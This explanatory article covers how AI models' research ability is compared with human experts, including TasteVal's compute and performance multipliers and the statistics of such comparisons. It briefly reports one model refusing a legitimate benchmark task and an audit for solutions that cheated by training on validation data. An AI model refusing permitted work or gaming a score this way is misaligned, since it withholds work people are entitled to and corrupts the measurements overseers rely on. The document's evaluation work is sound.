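Both human scores result from how Anthropic sorted the questions. No model could beat the panel on the first set, while one correct answer was enough to beat it on the second. Anthropic writes that on some of the difficult tasks Claude "outperforms panels of five domain experts". Haiku 4.5 also meets that standard, though it got about one answer in 20 right.

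Combining the two sets gives a more useful comparison. The panel solved 76 of the 99 questions (77 per cent), and Mythos Preview averaged about 70 per cent. The panel's score draws on several attempts by different people, while the model's is for a typical single attempt, so one expert working alone would presumably have scored below 77 per cent, possibly well below 70. Anthropic concludes that current models are on a par with human experts, but readers would need the experts' individual scores to check this.

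Which questions count as solvable or difficult also depends partly on luck. Suppose all 99 questions were equally hard, and each of five experts had an independent 25 per cent chance of solving each one. All five would fail on about 24 per cent of the questions. Those questions would look beyond human ability, but a new panel of five similar experts would together solve about three-quarters of them.

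The models did much worse on the real questions that the panel had failed to solve, so the real questions varied in difficulty. Other specialists might still have solved some of the 23. The Decoder notes that nobody knows whether a larger or different panel could have.

Mythos Preview's 30 per cent is still meaningful, because the answers don't depend on expert opinion. The model found correct answers that the panel had missed. The figure may understate its performance, since Anthropic accepts that some questions could be impossible. If eight of the 23 were impossible, the model would have solved about 45 per cent of the rest.

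Anthropic's look at how the earlier Opus 4.6 worked suggests two reasons why models succeeded where the experts had failed. The model could draw on knowledge from a huge number of papers, so it sometimes didn't need to combine several databases as a person would. When it was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on.

However, Opus 4.6 could not reliably repeat many of its successes on the difficult questions. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse how often models got the same question right in five attempts. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86 per cent four or five times. Of the difficult questions it solved at least once, it solved 44 per cent four or five times and another 44 per cent only once or twice.

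Some of those occasional successes could be guesses. On a question with ten plausible answers, five independent random guesses would include the right one about 41 per cent of the time. A scientist who didn't already know the answer would have no easy way to tell which of the five attempts was right. A second panel of experts, each allowed several attempts at the 23 questions, would show how often people also get the right answer by chance.

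## Measuring how much experimentation models and experts need

In Anthropic's test of next-step decisions, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, avoids this problem. A person or a model chooses experiments for an AI research problem, a separate agent runs them, and a scoring program measures the result. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much computing time people and models needed to do equally well.

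### Separating research from programming

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work in two to measure research taste without also measuring programming skill. The person or model taking the test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A programming agent, called the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then proposes the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

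The split works only if each side keeps to its own job. A vague request such as "clean up the data" would leave the important decisions to the Coder, while a request full of code would bring programming skill back into the test. A language model therefore checks every request and rejects any that is too vague or too detailed. Another model checks the Coder's reports and sends back any that interpret the results or suggest what to try next.

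Each run has one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of real time. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using them up. The 120-hour limit hardly mattered, because no expert and only 1.3 per cent of model runs reached it. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time.

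The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Each is scored on a continuous scale with no pass mark and plenty of room above what the experts achieved. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in a future model's training data, but this also means that outsiders can't check whether the tasks suit people and models equally well.

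They did publish an example left out of the test. The Researcher has a pool of about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them for training a small language model. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting new text, with each language counting equally. But the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

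In the sample first experiment, the Researcher gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens and filters nothing out. The Zulu text has to appear more than four times to fill its share. Sensible next steps include reducing the repetition, removing menus and spam, or looking for pages that resemble the cleaner text used for scoring. Each attempt uses chip time, so the order in which the Researcher tries them matters.

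After each experiment that produces a solution, the Researcher sees that solution's score on a validation set. The Researcher chooses which solution to enter for the final score, which comes from a hidden test set. This choice also takes judgement, since the solution with the best validation score may have scored well by chance.

### The experts and their conditions

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts as baseliners, all with research experience directly related to their tasks. The experts' recent employers included OpenAI, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Each task had at least two experts, who worked with the same budgets and Coder as the models. The median expert worked for 67 hours.

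The human baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, while a model's score is its average over six runs. Each task had three experts on average, so the baseline is higher than what a typical expert would achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn also measure the computing time people needed to reach each score by using the expert who reached it fastest. These choices make it harder for a model to outperform the experts.

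The experts' preparation also raised the baseline. Before seeing the full task, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review, with only a rough idea of the problem. This gave them some of the background that a model gets from training. The specialists in Wen and colleagues' test of research ideas did not have that background.

The Coder did the experts' programming, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which many researchers now do. This restriction probably lowered the baseline too.

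The experts also seem to have needed time to learn how to write for the Coder. In the best expert attempts, the checking model rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. Across all the expert runs, the rejection rate was 69 per cent lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no chip time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the experts underperformed. A practice session would have shown more convincingly whether they did.

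The Coder and the checking model are both versions of Claude, which might make the Researcher's role easier for a Claude model. The rejection rates show little evidence of this, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had only 0.6 proposals rejected per run.

### Two multipliers from one run

Jaffe and Sherburn compute the gap in two ways. The compute multiplier compares the time needed to reach the same score:

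compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach score s ÷ model's computing time to reach score s

Here s is the lower of the two final scores, which is the highest score that both runs reached. The performance multiplier compares the final scores, however much computing time each took:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) ÷ (expert's final score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution that any serious attempt should beat. Subtracting it removes credit for progress that takes no skill.

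The paper illustrates both formulas with a single run. The scale sets the naive score at 0 and the expert's final score, reached after 40 hours, at 1. The model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, so its compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2 and its performance multiplier is 1.5.

For a weaker model, the compute multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by the model's total time. If a model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the model's compute multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, and its performance multiplier is 0.6.

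The formula always counts all 40 hours of the weaker run, which can make a gap look larger. If the expert had reached her final score after 25 hours and then found nothing better, a model that reached the same score in 20 hours would still have a multiplier of 2. Counting only the time she took to reach that score would give 1.25. The argument for counting all 40 hours is that she had the other 15 hours available and did not improve her score in them.

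Jaffe and Sherburn combine compute multipliers across runs and tasks using the geometric mean, which treats "four times as fast" and "four times as slow" as equal and opposite. A model with multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets an overall multiplier of 1. An ordinary average would give 2.1 and make the model look well ahead.

A compute multiplier of 2.3 means that a model reaches the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours, on average. It doesn't mean that the model could reach that score in 40 hours with fewer than half the chips. When experiments run in sequence, each result can guide the next one, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments at the same time.

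### Reference points for weak and strong models

A direct comparison with the experts only works for models whose ability is roughly similar to theirs. Suppose an expert's first solution takes one hour and scores 0.3. Models that finish at 0.05 and 0.25 would both get a multiplier of 1 ÷ 40, despite the real difference between them, because the expert has no recorded score below 0.3.

Very strong models present the opposite problem. If two models pass the expert's final score after 20 hours, each gets a multiplier of 2, even if one finishes with a score of 1.1 and the other with a score of 3.

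Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as reference points in addition to the experts. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if they had been released on the same date as Opus 4.8. They then convert the result into expert units using "bridging" models, which are close enough in ability to two neighbouring references to be compared with both.

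Suppose a bridging model has a multiplier of 1.5 against the experts and 1.2 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 is then 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as efficient as the experts. If a newer model has a multiplier of 2 against Opus 5.0, its multiplier against the experts is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The real calculation averages over several bridging models and estimates a separate conversion rate for each task.

The chain assumes that the conversion rate between two references is the same at every score, which may not be true. A model could be twice as fast as the experts at finding easy improvements but no faster at finding hard ones. The multipliers for the newest models depend on this assumption because those models are compared with the experts through Opus 5.0. The trend's doubling time, however, barely changed when Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts.

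### What the models scored

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are some of their results, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Opus 5.0, forced extra thinking | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 (1.08–1.61) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
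| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 was the most efficient, but the size of its lead is very uncertain because the interval around its compute multiplier corresponds to reaching the experts' 40-hour score in anywhere from about 9 to 35 hours. Its final results were only 14 per cent better than the experts', measured from the naive score. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its multiplier, which becomes 2.25.

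The second row shows how much elicitation can matter. Models normally wait while an experiment runs, but in this version Opus 5.0 had to keep working until the experiment finished or it had produced 200,000 tokens of thinking and other output. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely. On the six tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used to compare thinking settings, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary Opus 5.0 and cost 53 per cent more. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement could be due to chance.

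Opus 5.0 with forced thinking ranks below Opus 5.5 on computing time but above it on the final result. This can happen when one model reaches a good score early and then stalls, while another starts more slowly and keeps improving. The difference on computing time is not statistically significant, so the order may be due to chance.

Models have become better at using the whole budget. Only 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the time adjusting its settings.

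Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder could have held models back, since a researcher who writes the code may notice things that never reach a report. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split, and it cost about half as much. They did not run a similar test with experts, so it is unknown whether the split held people back.

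Cheating doesn't explain the leading scores either. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model-based auditor to look for solutions that broke the rules, most often by training on the validation data. They checked each flagged solution and threw out the confirmed violations. The auditor flagged none of the final entries from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or the ordinary Opus 5.0.

### Why one trend is so much steeper

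The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change in pace. If these rates held for a year, the compute multiplier would rise 16-fold and the performance multiplier would less than double.

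Both trends come from the same runs. They differ mainly because improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. Suppose the expert's score rises by 0.15 every time the hours double, from 0.70 after 10 hours to 0.85 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. Five models improve in the same pattern but start from different levels:

| Model's final score | Where the two runs match | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
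|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Expert reached 0.70 in 10 hours | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | Expert reached 0.85 in 20 hours | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | Both reached 1.00 in 40 hours | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.15 | Model reached 1.00 in 20 hours | 2 | 1.15 |
| 1.30 | Model reached 1.00 in 10 hours | 4 | 1.30 |

From one row to the next, the final score rises by the same small amount while the compute multiplier doubles. Over the whole table, the compute multiplier rises 16-fold, but the performance multiplier only nearly doubles.

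This invented pattern is close to some of the real results. GPT-5.2 had a compute multiplier of 0.28 and a performance multiplier of 0.70, much like the first row, and Opus 5.5 had 2.30 and 1.14, much like the fourth. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier was about eight times GPT-5.2's, and its performance multiplier was about 60 per cent higher. The pattern fits less well for Opus 5.0 with forced thinking, which finished almost as high as the last row but was only about half as efficient.

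The two multipliers would be equal if scores rose in proportion to hours worked. A model that worked twice as fast as an expert would then reach the expert's final score after 20 hours and finish with twice that score.

Which trend matters more depends on what a company needs. A company short of chips would care more about the compute multiplier, because it shows how much sooner the next result could arrive. A company that wants the best possible model from a fixed amount of computing would care more about the performance multiplier, which has risen much more slowly.

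The steadier performance trend doesn't rule out a recent acceleration either. If its pace changed, the most likely date was also the release of GPT-5.2, but a steady trend would produce an apparent change at least as large about 12 per cent of the time.

### Low costs and clear scores

An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123, including wages at $119 an hour. One expert run cost about as much as 32 model runs. Jaffe and Sherburn think the comparison understates what models can do, because a laboratory could spend the difference on letting the model think longer, or on running it many times and keeping the best attempt.

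For four of the tasks, they also plotted scores against total spending. Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the best expert for less money, so it has no expenditure horizon, METR's term for the budget at which people catch up. Nearly all of the saving is in wages, because forty hours on the chip cost $100 whoever directs the experiments. A laboratory with plenty of money but too few chips would therefore benefit mostly from the compute multiplier.

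The tasks also suit models in some ways. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, there is little random noise, and the Researcher always has a reliable measure of progress. Real research often lacks such a measure. A team trying to make a model more honest, for example, has to decide how to measure honesty before it can tell whether an experiment worked.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the models knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The models had no validation data and saw no scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted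 the hidden score poorly.

With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had the scoring rule when they set their baseline, and withholding it would presumably have slowed them too. The result shows that models benefit from clear scoring, but not that they benefit more than people do.

Another difference is scale, since the tasks use a single chip while the leading laboratories run large experiments on many chips at once. Jaffe and Sherburn expect that a multiplier for parallel work would probably grow faster than theirs. They also rated their tasks on METR's list of 16 features that make real work messy. The tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. They point out that they rated their own tasks and that the missing features are among the most important in frontier research.

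### Telling a real effect from noise

The experts were better at judging whether a result was due to chance. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. If two such runs score 0.80 and 0.83, a 0.02 gain after a change to the model may also be due to chance.

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different starting values. This evidence comes from reading transcripts, and the skill was not scored separately, so the size of the experts' advantage is unknown.

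The experts also worked in smaller steps. They usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. The best expert attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments and five cancellations per run, compared with 24 and fewer than one for Fable 5.1. Experts also questioned a helper model about the Coder's progress far more often. Fable 5.1 may have overtaken the experts despite working less carefully, in which case more care would increase its lead. But repeating experiments uses chip time, so the less careful approach may also have helped on tasks where scores vary little.

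A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip the experiment and save the chip time. To test this skill separately, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. For each prediction, they gave the model a description of the experiment and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run.

The simplest prediction is that the score won't change. Even the best possible prediction would have some error, because training and scoring vary randomly. Models have closed about half the gap in error between these two predictions, and at the current rate they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030. This improvement is much slower than the recent rise in the compute multiplier, so better prediction of scores probably accounts for only part of that rise. No people made the same predictions, so it isn't known whether the experts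 were any better at it.

### New ideas and the choice of problem

Better use of chip time could come from applying known methods well or from inventing new ones. To see which, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final entries into four classes. "Tuned" entries follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings. "Composed" entries combine published methods in a new way. "Modified" entries change the structure of at least one method, and "invented" entries contain a component that isn't in the literature.

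Fable 5.0 classed none of the 540 as invented and found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones. Most entries were composed in runs with a compute multiplier of at least 0.5, and most were tuned in runs below that. Modified entries were rare in models older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their entries, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. The result therefore can't show that people are more inventive than models. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to develop a new method, or known methods were good enough. Jaffe and Sherburn consider the result a reason for caution about the trend, which could slow once further progress requires new ideas.

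TasteVal also doesn't test how well a model chooses problems. Every Researcher is given a question that somebody else considered worth answering and a score that defines success. Much of a senior researcher's value lies in deciding which question to ask, so a model with a high compute multiplier could still spend its chip time on work that nobody needs.

Models have done less well on tests of that side of research taste. In a study described in *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and proposed small experiments inspired by it. Most of the experiments were sound, and many could check a paper's claims for a few dollars. But most either tested the paper itself or took a step many researchers would have thought of, and few opened a new direction.

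*IdeaTaste* tested problem choice on a much larger scale, with more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four research areas. It limited the models to literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models' proposals fell behind the human work on concrete approaches and cited different literature. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates a research community, which is not quite the same as choosing good problems, because an excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

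Neither test gives people and models the same chip and asks each to decide what to study. *rTaste* suggests a similar test as a next step. An agent would divide a fixed research budget among its own experiments and change its plans after the first results, and human researchers would do the same with an equal budget. The human results would provide a baseline for deciding what is worth investigating.

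## How certain a gap is, and whether it is growing

On TasteVal, the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is so wide that the model's true lead over the experts could be slight or very large. To interpret any score gap, a reader needs to know how much of it could be due to chance. If the gap grows from one model to the next, the reader also needs to know whether the models improved or the test changed.

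### Cases, people and runs

A score gap depends partly on chance, because it varies with the cases chosen, the people tested and the run of the model that is scored. A different set of 100 crash investigations might have suited the model better, and a different group of engineers might have scored higher. A model tested twice on the same cases will usually give some different answers, because its output is partly random. People's answers also vary from day to day, but this is hard to measure because someone who has already judged a case can't judge it again as if it were new.

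The choice of cases counts as a source of error only if the score is meant to apply beyond those cases. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. If only these 100 investigations mattered, repeated runs could measure a model's score almost exactly. Most readers want to know about investigations outside the test, so the interval has to be wider.

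The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one set of cases to another. For a proportion p on n independent cases:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also gives the formula for the difference between two independent scores:

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

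Charts often show the human baseline as a horizontal line, as if it were exact. Suppose a model scores 66 per cent on 100 cases and five engineers average 60 per cent. The model's standard error is 4.7 points, so if the engineers' average were exact, the model's six-point lead would have a 95 per cent interval from −3 to 15. But if individual engineers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 points, and the interval widens to between −7 and 19. With thirty engineers it would be −4 to 16, and adding cases would then narrow the interval more than adding engineers.

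TasteVal's intervals leave out the error from the choice of experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn hold the experts' results fixed. Each task had only three experts on average, and the best score can vary a good deal from one group of three to another. If experts' scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three scores has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces this variation, but the lower limit for Opus 5.5 is only 1.15. Including the error from the choice of experts might bring that limit below 1, and the lead would then no longer be statistically significant.

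When a model grades the answers, the choice of judge adds an error that doesn't shrink as the number of cases grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 responses from a safety test. About 60 per cent of the variance in the overall result came from differences in how strict the judges were and from their disagreements over particular responses. In his safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. Anthropic's next-step results come from one Claude judge, so an interval computed from the 129 moments leaves this error out.

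### Intervals for the next-step test and TASTE

Treating every case as independent gives these intervals for the main scores in Anthropic's next-step test and in TASTE, the test of research proposals:

| Score | Cases | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step test, Mythos Preview: 64% | 129 | 4.2 points | 56–72% |
| Next-step test, Opus 4.5: 51% | 129 | 4.4 points | 42–60% |
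| TASTE, held-out researchers: 77% | 85 | 4.6 points | 68–86% |
| TASTE, Fable 5: 60% | 92 | 5.1 points | 50–70% |

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in the next-step test has a standard error of √(4.2² + 4.4²), or 6.1 points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 to 25 points. Mythos Preview is probably better than Opus 4.5 on this test, but the true improvement could be tiny or nearly twice the 13 points measured.

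That calculation doesn't account for both models being tested on the same moments. A paired analysis compares them moment by moment and usually gives a narrower interval, because some cases are easy or hard for every model. The percentages correspond to about 66 wins for Opus 4.5 and 83 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had won 27 moments that Opus 4.5 lost, and lost 10 that Opus 4.5 won, the interval for the rise would be about 4 to 22 points. If their results had instead differed on 65 moments, with Mythos Preview winning 41 and Opus 4.5 winning 24, the interval would be about 1 to 25 points, the same as in the unpaired calculation.

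Both patterns produce the same two published scores, so a paired analysis needs the result for each moment, which Anthropic hasn't released. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that, across many tests and pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the standard error of one score. As a rough guess, that would again give about 4 to 22 points here. Wang also found that variation between runs usually added more error to a paired difference than the choice of questions did, so running each model several times and averaging the results would probably make the comparison more precise.

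In TASTE, the 17-point gap between the researchers and Fable 5 has an interval of about 4 to 30 points. This interval excludes zero, even though the two separate intervals in the table overlap slightly, between 68 and 70 per cent. Checking for overlap is therefore a poor substitute for computing the interval of the gap.

Fable 5's lead over chance is less secure, because it was the best of 19 models. If 19 models had each picked a side at random in every pair and stuck to it, the highest score would on average be almost 60 per cent and the lowest just over 40. The actual scores ranged from about 41 to 60. Baig and colleagues have some further evidence that Fable 5 has real skill. Its score rose from 48 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 at the maximum, and from 46 to 58 when it rated proposals one at a time. But all these results depend on the same small collection of proposals.

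### Why repeated material widens the interval

TASTE's 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, so each proposal appears in 3.7 pairs on average and in as many as ten. A single error in interpreting a proposal that appears ten times may therefore lower Fable 5's score, or the human baseline, by several points.

Because some proposals appear in more than one pair, the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 unrelated ones, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table. If the repetition halved the effective number of pairs, Fable 5's interval would be 46 to 74 per cent, and the interval for its gap with the researchers would be −2 to 36 points. The actual reduction is unknown, but the repetition clearly matters, because removing the four most common proposals roughly halved the gap.

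Statisticians call a group of related cases a cluster. If n cases fall into equal clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of r, then:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

When r is 0, the clusters make no difference, and when r is 1, each cluster counts as only one case. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for clustering by passage.

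The next-step test may have clusters too, because one researcher could have supplied several of the moments. Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers there were. If there were 20, with about six moments each, and results for the same researcher had a correlation of 0.1, the 129 moments would give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The interval for the 13-point rise, without pairing, would then run from −2 to 28.

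### What a bootstrap can and can't do

Where formulas become awkward, researchers often use a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing at random from its results. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn drew at two levels, tasks and runs. A program draws eight tasks at random from the original eight, putting each back after drawing it, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws runs from each chosen task in the same way and recomputes the multiplier. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

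Resampling whole tasks accounts for the similarity between the six runs on each task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for questions that appear in several wordings, resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings.

A model's multipliers on different TasteVal tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, so the choice of tasks accounts for most of the uncertainty. More runs can't fix that. In an invented example, suppose a model's multiplier is 2. It varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings, and between runs on one task with a standard deviation of one doubling. The squared standard error, in doublings, is:

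1.4² ÷ number of tasks + 1² ÷ total number of runs

This gives very different returns on extra runs and extra tasks:

| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% interval around a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1.0–4.0 |
| 8 | 600 | 1.0–3.9 |
| 32 | 6 | 1.4–2.8 |

Running the same tasks a hundred times as often hardly changes the interval, while using four times as many tasks halves its width, measured in doublings. With only eight tasks, a bootstrap can also make the interval somewhat too narrow, because it only resamples those eight.

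METR's work on time horizons shows that adding tasks can make an estimate more certain. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete half the time. METR (2026) estimates it with a three-level bootstrap that draws families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. With the larger test, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

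### Why "no significant difference" is not a tie

At medium reasoning effort, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.97 on TasteVal, where 1 would mean a tie with the experts. The difference from 1 is far from significant, but the interval, 0.58 to 1.81, is too wide to establish a tie. The model might need anywhere from 0.55 to 1.7 times as much computing time as the experts.

A difference is "not significant" when the data are compatible with no difference, but the same data may be equally compatible with a large one. Small studies have wide confidence intervals, so a developer who wanted to report no significant difference from experts could test few cases and few experts. Likewise, the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters does not show that the two perform equally well.

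In Jaffe and Sherburn's check on the split between Researcher and Coder, Opus 4.8 did about equally well with and without the split, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could have reduced its efficiency by nearly a third.

To support a claim of parity, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter in practice. They then claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In the usual version, the whole 90 per cent interval has to fit inside the margin. With a margin of five points, some possible results would be:

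| Model's lead over experts | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −10 to 10 | No | Not shown |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| 3 points | 2 to 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 points | 4 to 20 | Yes | Not shown |

The first row shows roughly what two independent scores of 60 per cent would give on 129 cases each. Even if the two scores came out identical, each would need about 520 cases for the interval to fit inside the margin. Pairing the scores case by case would usually reduce that number.

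Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, so that they can't choose one the results happen to satisfy. That study also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, so finding one would show a fault in the method.

The right margin depends on the decision. A five-point margin might be acceptable for suggesting which log to read first but not for deciding whether to wipe the logs. An employer who would welcome a model that beat its engineers only has to rule out the model being worse than them by more than the margin.

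### Measuring growth with an unfair baseline

Even an unfair baseline, like the one in Anthropic's next-step test, can serve as a yardstick for comparing models over time. Simple arithmetic shows why. If the human baseline is H and two successive models score A and B, the growth in the gap is:

(B − H) − (A − H) = B − A

When two gaps are measured against the same human score, subtracting one from the other cancels that score, along with any error in it. The same holds for ratios. If the ratio of the AI's score to the human score doubles, the AI's score has doubled, whoever the experts were.

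An error in the baseline does change the date when models overtake people. If better experts were twice as efficient as those in TasteVal, every multiplier would halve, and Opus 5.5's would fall from 2.30 to 1.15. At one doubling every 3.0 months, models would have passed the better experts three months later than they passed those in TasteVal.

Growth can also be more certain than any single score, because an unusually easy set of tasks tends to raise every model's score. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in their trend than in any one multiplier. They recalculated the recent doubling time under many changes to the method, and the typical result was always between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Most resamples showed a change of pace even without the two newest models. The date of the change is less certain. It fell at the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48 per cent of resamples, and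 at a nearby release in most of the others.

METR (2026) makes a similar argument in a note on the limitations of time horizons. The tasks range so widely in length that the slope of the trend would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Adding random errors to the human times also had little effect.

A systematic error is more serious. If METR overestimated how long people take on the longest tasks, it would exaggerate the horizons of only the newest models, because older ones can't do those tasks. In the 2026 test, METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. So an error in the human baseline cancels out when models are compared only if it is the same at every level of difficulty.

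### How a yardstick stops working

A fixed baseline also doesn't help if the test becomes easier for new models for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

The clearest recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public code. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so each model must have seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a setting that the problem description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed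 that it knew the setting from the software's release notes.

Faulty problems also limited how high a model could fairly score on the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions because they didn't match one particular way of writing the code. These faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. Near that level, a slowdown in progress may be weak evidence about ability, and further gains may come from remembering the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

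Keeping test material secret reduces the risk of leaks. TasteVal's tasks are private. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Anthropic's next-step test uses its own sessions, and outsiders can't check whether any of those sessions entered later models' training data.

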